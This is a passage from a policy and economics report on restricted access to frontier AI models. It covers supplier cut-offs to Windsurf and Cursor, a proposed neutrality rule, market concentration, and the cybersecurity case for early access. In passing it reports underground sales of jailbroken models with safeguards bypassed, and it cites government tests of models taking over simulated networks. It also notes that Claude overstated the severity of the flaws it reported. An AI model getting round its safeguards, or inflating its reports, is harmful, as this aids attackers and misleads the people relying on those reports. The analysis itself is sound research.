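These two findings can both be true, because a developer may keep an app on sale while doing little to improve it. A small security firm without access to a restricted model might likewise stay in business while its scanner falls behind. Selective access could hurt that firm more than these restrictions hurt app developers, because some of its competitors would still have the better model.

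### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy proposal published at Vanderbilt University. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion.

When Anthropic launched Claude 4 later that month, Windsurf got no direct access, although Cursor and another coding tool, Devin, did, according to The American Bazaar (2025). In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all its direct capacity for older Claude models. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) reports that the company looked for capacity from other suppliers, removed the older Claude models from its free plan and cut the price of using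 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, but some left for competing tools.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, since it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Ramzanali and Rajan think Anthropic also had an incentive to cut access because it sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

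The events of July fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. On 16 July, two days after Cognition's purchase was announced, Windsurf said that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Devin also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a competitor that did not belong to OpenAI.

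Windsurf went without direct access to Claude's newest version for about eight weeks. It is hard to tell whether this did lasting damage, because the company's sale fell through and its chief executive left at almost the same time. The speed of the cut-off was also a problem, because with a few months' warning instead of a few days', Windsurf could have arranged more capacity before its customers noticed.

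### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI gave Cursor much more time. Its August notice set the shutoff for 12 November, the latest date their contract allowed, but also said that Cursor would not get future models such as GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI distrusted SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, partly because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had broken OpenAI's terms by distilling its models.

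Cursor already had a substitute in Grok 4.5, which it launched with SpaceX's AI division in July, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Its developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly. The investor Tunguz cites Cursor's response that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and adds that Anthropic increased Cursor's supply of Claude the same day. If the figure is right, Cursor had little to fear from losing OpenAI as a supplier.

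The cut-off never took effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT‑6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that technical progress by both companies had made the deal possible, and that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI’s models and their outputs.

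Cursor therefore went without Astra on its standard service for about three months. Developers change coding tools easily, so the gap could matter, but there is no public evidence that Cursor lost many customers because of it. OpenAI's stated reason is also more believable because OpenAI gave Cursor its newest models once OpenAI had better protection against copying. A company that mainly wanted to weaken a competitor would have had little reason to do that.

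Both disputes concerned who owned the company buying access, and both ended within months. Windsurf regained access after a different company bought it, and Cursor regained it after its owner accepted new conditions. Companies without a wealthy owner or a popular product may find it harder to negotiate. European law would not help them much, because its rules on switching cloud services protect customers who want to leave a supplier but not those whose supplier drops them.

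### The case for neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a legal neutrality rule that would forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between similarly situated API customers in access, speed, price or quality. Developers would also have to apply the same standard to their own products and those of companies they have invested in. American law has long imposed similar duties on telephone companies, and English courts have required innkeepers to serve travellers since at least the fourteenth century.

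The argument is mainly about conflicts of interest. A developer may compete with its customers or own shares in some of them. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal AI company, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour it over other legal start-ups.

Competition between developers may not be enough protection, in their view, because the market could become a "serial monopoly" in which each developer leads for only a few months. During that time, customers that depended on the leader's model would be at its mercy, and early advantages could build up into lasting ones.

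Their own market data give some reason for doubt. OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40%. A short lead could still permanently damage a start-up that depends on one model, but Windsurf, their main example, regained access to Claude within weeks.

The rule would let developers refuse service in cases of illegal activity, efforts by hostile countries, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Developers could also sell different levels of service at different prices, as long as they did not discriminate unreasonably. Ramzanali and Rajan have little faith in voluntary promises. They prefer an act of Congress because an FTC rule would be challenged in court and separate antitrust suits would have to deal with one developer at a time.

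The main objection is that a supplier needs to be able to refuse customers who copy its models. The owner of a popular coding tool could train a competing model on the huge number of answers the tool receives from the supplier's model. Copying is hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use, and the copy might already be on sale by the time the supplier had proved its case to a regulator.

If a neutrality law had applied to OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX, OpenAI could have argued that SpaceX was not in the same position as other customers, because companies it now owned had broken their agreements. But the exceptions that Ramzanali and Rajan describe do not expressly cover copying, so OpenAI could not have been sure of winning. The law might also have left OpenAI with less bargaining power to get the protections it announced in December.

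The objection is weaker for Windsurf, which Anthropic did not publicly accuse of copying. Anthropic acted before OpenAI had completed its purchase of Windsurf, and the deal later fell through. Anthropic had good reason to worry about what OpenAI might learn as Windsurf's owner, but it could have waited for the sale and given longer notice. A neutrality law could let a developer refuse a customer that has broken its terms or poses a specific risk of copying, while barring it from acting on a press report.

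Applied to tiered access, a neutrality rule would probably still allow the vetting of security customers, because it makes an exception for security risks. The head start that Anthropic gave Claude Security in August would be harder to justify under the rule. A small vendor with a safe scanner would have a legal claim to the same model without proving that Anthropic is a monopolist.

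## How long a head start lasts

A company that waits two or three months for a new model, as Windsurf and Cursor did, may lose some sales. It falls behind for good only if a competitor uses that time to gain an advantage that lasts after both have equally good models. That can happen if customers find it hard or expensive to switch, if the competitor learns from its early work, or if it invests its early profits in staying ahead.

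### Three ways to keep a lead

Switching costs are the money and effort it takes to change supplier. A company that replaces its AI model may have to rebuild the links to its own software, set up permissions again and redo tests tuned to the old model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models. Closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, handled about 80% of its tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. Some customers were presumably paying for the better performance, so the price difference overstates switching costs.

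Customers switched models when they could save enough money. The start-up Lindy reportedly shifted all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. By July 2026 the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, down from 62% in January. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and a bank with a five-year security contract would switch much more slowly.

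Learning by doing means getting better at a task by repeating it. The best measurements of it come from factories. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed makers of memory chips through seven generations between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% on average each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. Little of this learning carried over to the next generation, so a firm that led in one had only a small advantage in the next.

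Firms also lose production experience over time. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) used data on the labour needed to build each Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner to estimate that the company lost about 40% of its production experience every year. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the labour needed per plane rose again. Experience building one version of the plane also only partly carried over to another.

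A new AI model probably makes some of an early user's experience obsolete in the same way. A security firm that spent April learning how to instruct Mythos Preview may have had to relearn part of that when Mythos 5 replaced it in June. The firm's records of confirmed flaws would stay useful for longer. But Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a revision of their earlier paper on market concentration, notes that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. It also cites work showing that such data can favour firms that are behind, if each additional batch is worth much less than the last.

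A leader can also spend its early profits on advantages that outlast its lead. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that secrecy and patents are unlikely to keep new AI developers out for long. They expect lasting advantages to come from complementary assets, the other things a company needs to make and sell its product, such as computing power and private data. Google, Meta and Amazon, for example, all built their platforms on technology that their competitors understood.

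A developer could use the revenue from an eight-week lead to secure data centres for years, and a security firm could use a higher share price to buy other companies. In November CrowdStrike, a Glasswing launch partner, agreed to buy the cloud security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, all in its own shares, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026). There is no public evidence that access to Mythos helped CrowdStrike make the deal, but acquisitions like this could make a temporary gain permanent.

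### An eight-week lead that fades, and one that grows

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical security firm from earlier, gets a new model eight weeks before its competitor Birch. Once Birch has the model, both firms scan the same number of systems each week. Each firm's costs fall by 20% every time its experience doubles, as costs did for memory chips.

Once Birch has used the model for eight weeks, Alder has used it for 16. Alder has twice the experience, so its scans cost 20% less. When Birch reaches 24 weeks, Alder has 32 and its scans cost 9% less. After Birch's first full year the difference is 4.5%. In general, when Birch has had the model for t weeks, Alder's cost as a share of Birch's is:

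((t + 8) / t)^−0.322

The exponent gives a 20% fall per doubling. Alder's advantage shrinks even if it forgets nothing and no new model appears, because an eight-week head start matters less as both firms gain experience.

The lead grows if Alder can use it to get further ahead on the next model. For example, early profits might pay for engineers who help Alder put the next model to work sooner than Birch does. Suppose each week of lead on the current model produces r weeks of lead on the next. The lead fades if r is below 1 and compounds if r is above 1.

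| Situation | Lead on 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head start, r = 0.5 | 8 weeks | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One head start, r = 1.25 | 8 weeks | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| An eight-week head start on every model, r = 0.5 | 8 weeks | 12 | 14 | 15 |

In the last row, the lead settles at about 16 weeks. Alder stays ahead because the developer keeps choosing it for early access, even though it loses half of each lead.

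The memory chip results suggest that r is well below 1 when a lead comes from experience alone. New versions of Mythos also came every few months, so a lead gained in April would already have had several chances to fade. Repeatedly giving the same security firms and other customers early access therefore looks more likely to entrench them than any single head start.

### Did the selected firms pull ahead?

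No published study seems to compare the sales or share prices of selected and excluded firms. The available figures are suggestive at best.

Shares of two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, rose 6.2% and nearly 5% on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*. Anthropic's announcements had typically made security stocks fall. Investors may have been relieved that Anthropic was treating the two companies as partners rather than replacing them, so the rise doesn't show what early access was worth.

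Stocks of firms that were not launch partners did well too. Webull (2026) listed the twelve stocks in a cybersecurity fund that had gained more than 20% in May by May 21. Fortinet, which was not a launch partner, gained the most, at 54%. The two launch partners on the list, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, gained 46% and 38%, an average of 42%, while the other ten companies averaged 31%. But two companies picked at random from the twelve would match the partners' average about one time in eight, so the difference could easily be luck. The list also leaves out every stock in the fund that gained 20% or less, and some of the ten may have been among Glasswing's unnamed members.

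Ordinary business news explains part of these gains. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that Fortinet's shares jumped 20% in a day after it raised its billings forecast.

CrowdStrike's sales have also grown quickly. In the quarter it reported in November, revenue was 28.3% higher than a year earlier and the new recurring revenue it added was 58% higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). The article attributes the growth to customers moving more of their security onto CrowdStrike's platform under a flexible licence. Growth in recurring revenue had sped up for five quarters in a row, so the trend began about six months before Glasswing.

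The most careful comparison of selected and excluded firms measures software flaws instead of money. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted the flaws that companies publicly disclosed in their products in the six months before and after the launch. He compared 13 Glasswing members, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models.

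Relative to the Chinese firms, the members' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per company each month. Flaws that the average member's own staff found and the company published rose from about four a month to 32. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the members were not just reporting trivial ones.

For a British or American security start-up, competitors outside China matter more than Chinese ones. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large firms from outside China, nine of them security vendors. Relative to these firms, the members' increase was about 40% and only marginally significant. This comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The members' increase relative to the Chinese firms was also modest in April and May, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two results.

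Once a company has fixed a flaw, its product stays safer after the head start ends. An excluded competitor can fix its own flaws when it gets an equal model, and the advantage should then shrink. Mosk's study cannot show whether it does, because the Chinese firms never got access and the data on the other firms end too soon.

Excluded firms also got unexpected help from independent researchers, who search companies' software for flaws and often earn rewards. Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Mosk warns that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, the members' early access indirectly made their competitors' products safer too.

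None of this shows that members won customers. A bank may not even be pleased that its supplier has just disclosed twice as many flaws as usual.

### Concentration among the developers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with equal shares give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

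*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the HHI for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and the four largest developers' combined share dropped from about 95% to 81%. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

The method is too weak to support that conclusion. Du had no data on how much customers bought, so he estimated market shares from a proxy that he never identifies. OpenAI's share contributes 4,225 points to the first figure and 1,156 to the last. That drop is larger than the fall in the whole index, so the result depends almost entirely on two estimates of OpenAI's share that readers cannot check.

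Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated" because its HHI is below 2,500. But American competition authorities lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800 in 2023, and the market's HHI of 2,086 is above that. Du's data end in March 2026, before Glasswing began, so they cannot show the effects of tiered access.

Business spending appears more concentrated than Du's estimate. In the 2025 figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic's 40% share and OpenAI's 27% share give an HHI of 2,329 before counting Google or any other company.

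Share of tokens can also differ greatly from share of spending. The four American developers' closed models handled 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in July. If the rest went to open models and everyone paid the average prices of 2025, the closed models would still have accounted for about 70% of spending. Their token count had also grown almost fortyfold since January 2025, because the whole market was growing so fast.

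But the leader of a concentrated market can still change. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, while OpenAI still led in users and revenue. Its commercial lead lasted longer than its technical one, as one would expect if customers are slow to switch, but a year later Anthropic had overtaken it in business spending.

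Competition seems to push down the price of old capabilities much faster than the price of new ones. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves about every 1.1 years, while the price of the most expensive models shows no clear trend. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, which reasons at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, which did about as well on mathematics and science tests, for $0.55. A few months later OpenAI was charging $10 for o1's successor, o3. OpenAI had only months before a competitor offered similar performance for much less, but it could charge a high price again for its next model.

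### How far behind the open-weight models are

An excluded firm can use an open-weight model instead, and for general work it may not have to wait long for one that matches the model it was denied. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored about as well on a broad index of abilities as Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier. Kimi K3 was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

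The lag is longer in cybersecurity. According to Mosk, the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed on cybersecurity tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. Mosk also gives scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. The last column shows the tier gap τ, the share of Mythos Preview's score that each model lacks.

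| Model | How customers get it | ExploitBench score | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected customers | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | General sale | 40.7 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General sale | 38.1 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.5 looks like a weaker substitute in these scores than it did in the press reports from April. The result was similar in another test, where Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of 898 real flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, a τ of 0.24. Both tests measure how well a model writes attacks, so the gap matters most to firms that test their clients' defences.

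If the seven-month lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it by about November. It could well take longer, because Mythos Preview was already far ahead of the American models available to the public.

Copying a better model through distillation can shorten the wait, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* explains why it may work less well for long tasks. If the copy has a 1% chance at each step of straying from what the original would do, its chance of straying at least once in T steps is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, or about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. The copy was trained only on the original's successful path, so it has not learned how to recover from its own mistakes. Network attacks can take dozens of steps, so open-weight models may catch up more slowly at them than at answering questions.

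The same paper compares how stock markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but the biggest losers were different.

| Price change | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI, maker of GLM-5.2 | Not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, another Chinese developer | Not available | −17.1% |
| Futures linked to OpenAI | Not available | −5.0% |
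| Futures linked to Anthropic | Not available | −1.8% |

DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply, so investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 gave customers another supplier of a nearly top-level model, though it was not especially cheap. The paper argues that the additional supplier hurt developers that had little besides a good model, while companies with many users, large data centres and trusted contracts were better protected.

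This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Company earnings moved prices in both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to the war between the United States and Iran. The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers can move the price. The paper does not separate these influences from the effect of the models.

Later events support the argument better. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it lacked the computing power to serve them. An excluded firm therefore needs either a provider that can run an equal model for it or enough chips to run one itself. Anthropic also soon released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the same index.

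### Developers that use their models first

The best argument that leads will grow is that the developers themselves can use a new model in their research before they sell it. If it helps them build the next model faster, one lead produces another. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and warn that the leading developer could pull further and further ahead if progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

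Suppose a developer uses a model for eight weeks before anyone else has an equal one. If the model makes research 25% faster, the developer does ten weeks of work in eight and gains two weeks. If the model makes research three times as fast, the developer gains 16 weeks, twice the original lead. Even if competitors then catch up in every other way, the lead grows whenever the model more than doubles the speed of research. If the original lead also persists, a much smaller speed-up is enough for the lead to grow.

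In 2024, Korinek and Vipra could cite little more than Google's statement that AI produced over a quarter of its new code. The evidence is now much stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

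OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Under the usual relationship between computing power and loss, the decline would have slowed.

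These results are striking, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going, and METR's figure doesn't show a sevenfold increase in research speed. An agent can finish nearly half of its short tasks without doubling the speed of a project if people still have to choose the tasks, check the results and wait for training runs. The loss could also have fallen faster because of more computing power, better data or ideas that people had without AI.

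More importantly, both reports cover only OpenAI. If Anthropic and Google are speeding up just as much, OpenAI's lead over them isn't growing. All three could still leave smaller developers further behind. The median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI can supply that at cost, but a start-up would have to pay the list price or use less.

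Rules on using a model for AI research may therefore affect competition between developers more than Glasswing does. If Anthropic's own researchers could use Fable 5 without the limits Anthropic set for rival developers, those limits deprived rivals of the tool they needed to catch up. Korinek and Vipra suggest the opposite policy of giving outsiders quick access to the leading developers' most capable tools, subject to safety.

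It should be possible to find out whether the gap is growing. If Anthropic and Google published their records of pretraining loss, METR could check whether their progress also sped up in early 2026. Each company measures loss on different text, so METR could not compare the levels, but it could compare the timing and size of any acceleration.

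## How much misuse restricted access prevents, and at what cost

A head start that weakens competition may still be worthwhile if it stops enough attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI defend their restrictions on this ground. There is good evidence that selected customers used the restricted models to find and fix flaws, but nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented.

### The race to patch

The case for giving defenders early access depends on timing. Software contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and a strong enough model can find them for anyone who uses it. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash a machine just by connecting to it. With early access, OpenBSD's maintainers can fix such a flaw before attackers have a model that could find it. If everyone gets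 the model on the same day, attackers can start using it immediately, while the maintainers still have to write a fix and get people to install it.

Suppose a partner finds a flaw on 10 April. Confirming and reporting it takes four weeks, writing the fix takes two, and most users install it within another six. Those users are safe by early July, so a head start protects them if it lasts until August but not if it ends in May. The last six weeks can be especially dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw.

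In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That would be long enough to fix a flaw found in April, provided somebody reported it promptly. But within weeks OpenAI was selling a fairly close rival, with safeguards.

Fixes to widely used software also protect firms outside the programme. A bank without Mythos benefits when Mozilla repairs its Firefox browser, but it gets no such help with software it wrote itself.

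### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or patched.

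The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The first column covers only flaws that Mythos Preview or a reviewer rated high or critical. The second column comes from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) and includes flaws of every severity, some of which other Claude models found.

| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
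| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the reported flaws as of May and 12% as of November. The columns count different things, so these figures don't show that patching slowed down, but they also don't suggest that maintainers were catching up. A patched flaw can still be dangerous because many users may not have installed the patch.

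The people who review and patch flaws are now the bottleneck. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after review. Another 3,225 went to maintainers without independent review, so some may be false alarms. In May, several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had fixed, so the typical wait is probably longer.

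Companies can fix their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Many of those may have been minor, but giving many companies a weaker model may sometimes get more flaws fixed than giving a few companies the strongest one.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's figures on behalf of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Almost five months after the launch, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude also seemed to overstate severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

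The reviewers' results from May support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62%. If the partners' total of 10,000 also relied on the model's ratings, the true number of serious flaws could be nearer 6,000, which would still be a lot.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people are evidently finding some of the same flaws, and attackers may be among them. When a flaw waits months for a reviewer, users of the affected software therefore lose much of the head start that was supposed to protect them.

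### What the models can do for an attacker

The best public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

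The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and separates two skills. In one of them, turning a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

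The improvement is less clear in the other skill, finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, but Glasswing members also had large free credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked free software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI scanners.

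Epoch AI's distinction both strengthens and weakens the argument for restriction. If Mythos Preview is mainly better at writing attacks, keeping it from the public hinders attackers more than it hinders a firm that only wants to scan its code. But the flaws that partners found are then weaker evidence for Glasswing, because a large grant of credits for public models might have achieved much of the same result. Defenders also use exploits to check that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both noticed how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised.

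According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. AISI ran these tests with safeguards off. The public can use GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on, so protection against its misuse now comes mostly from those safeguards and much less from a list of approved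 customers.

### Attacks since September

Attackers are already using AI models other than the restricted ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were selling custom models, AI hacking services and "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been bypassed.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software designed for legitimate security testing, which lets AI agents carry out an attack. They run it on cheap open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

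The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. The AI agents found forgotten passwords and unprotected systems that a human attacker might have missed for years, and they did it faster and more cheaply. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had published its annual report. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to break in through old weaknesses without exploiting the thousands of flaws that models have recently found.

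The autumn attacks partly support restricting access, because they show that criminals quickly adopt any cheap tool that works. If Mythos Preview had been available to everyone without safeguards, some criminals would surely have used it. But restricting it could not have prevented attacks that needed only an open model and a forgotten password.

People who are not on the customer list can also get access. There have been reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, and because of illegal resellers, the person using a model is not always the customer who paid for it. Anthropic's later limits on users and devices make resale harder.

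### Why nobody can count the attacks prevented

The number of patched flaws doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, because attackers never exploit most flaws. Many of the 629 patches in open-source software may have stopped nothing, though a single one may have prevented a disaster. Tests like AISI's show what a model can do when told to attack, but not how many people would use it that way. The NCSC's reports cover attacks that happened while Mythos was restricted, so they don't show how many would have happened in the same months if Mythos had been on open sale.

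The launch of GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence about the effects of a release without safeguards, because the model refused many dangerous requests. Some sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed in the months after it went on sale, although it was close to Mythos Preview on several tests.

A better study would track individual flaws. Once Anthropic has published the details of a flaw, researchers could check whether attackers exploited it and, if so, whether that was before or after the patch. They could then compare flaws that partners found early with similar ones in software that no partner had scanned. If attackers exploited the second group much more often, the head start probably helped. Some of the data already exists, because Anthropic's ledger lists the discovery date of each reported flaw.

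### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer holding back a model for fear of misuse. In February, OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

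OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little misuse. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates trained and published a model of the same size, so anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 had a substitute more than two months before the full release. The lack of visible harm after that suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, not that the delay had worked.

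The GPT-2 case is not a good reason to dismiss later warnings, because in 2019 OpenAI was guessing how people might use fluent text, while by April 2026 government testers had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated network. GPT-2 is still a useful precedent for how fast outsiders can catch up, which took the two graduates about six months.

### Defenders left without the model

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. Even if only 200,000 needed access, 99.9% of them did not have it.

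In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos, Abdine and colleagues (2026) asked the government to lift its order of 12 June, which had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and to assess AI risks openly in future. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that taking the best models from defenders is dangerous when Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

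The letter's signatories appealed against the government's order. They did not ask Anthropic to open Glasswing, and they praised Fable 5's safeguards, which they said were so strict that they had become a joke among security professionals. Many of the signatories run or work for companies that use such models or sell security products.

The letter says that losing Mythos-class models is dangerous for defenders. It also says, as Anthropic did, that other models could reproduce the results that alarmed the government. If so, defenders lost less than the letter suggests, because they could use those other models too.

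The loss might still be uneven. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are "bound by policy, attackers are not". A criminal can run a Chinese model or buy access from an illegal reseller, while a hospital can't buy from the reseller and may not be allowed to run a Chinese model on its patient systems.

Safeguards can hurt defenders as well. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw the Amazon findings that led to the order. She wrote that they involved prompts meant for defensive work, and that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. A filter can't easily distinguish a security team testing a flaw from a criminal who wants the same code.

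### Weighing harm against lost competition

A short appendix to *The Inference Bottleneck* weighs the harm that restricting access prevents against the market value lost. E is the harm expected if the developer releases the model without restriction, and G is the share of that harm that restriction prevents. L is the market value lost because of restriction, for example through higher prices and worse products.

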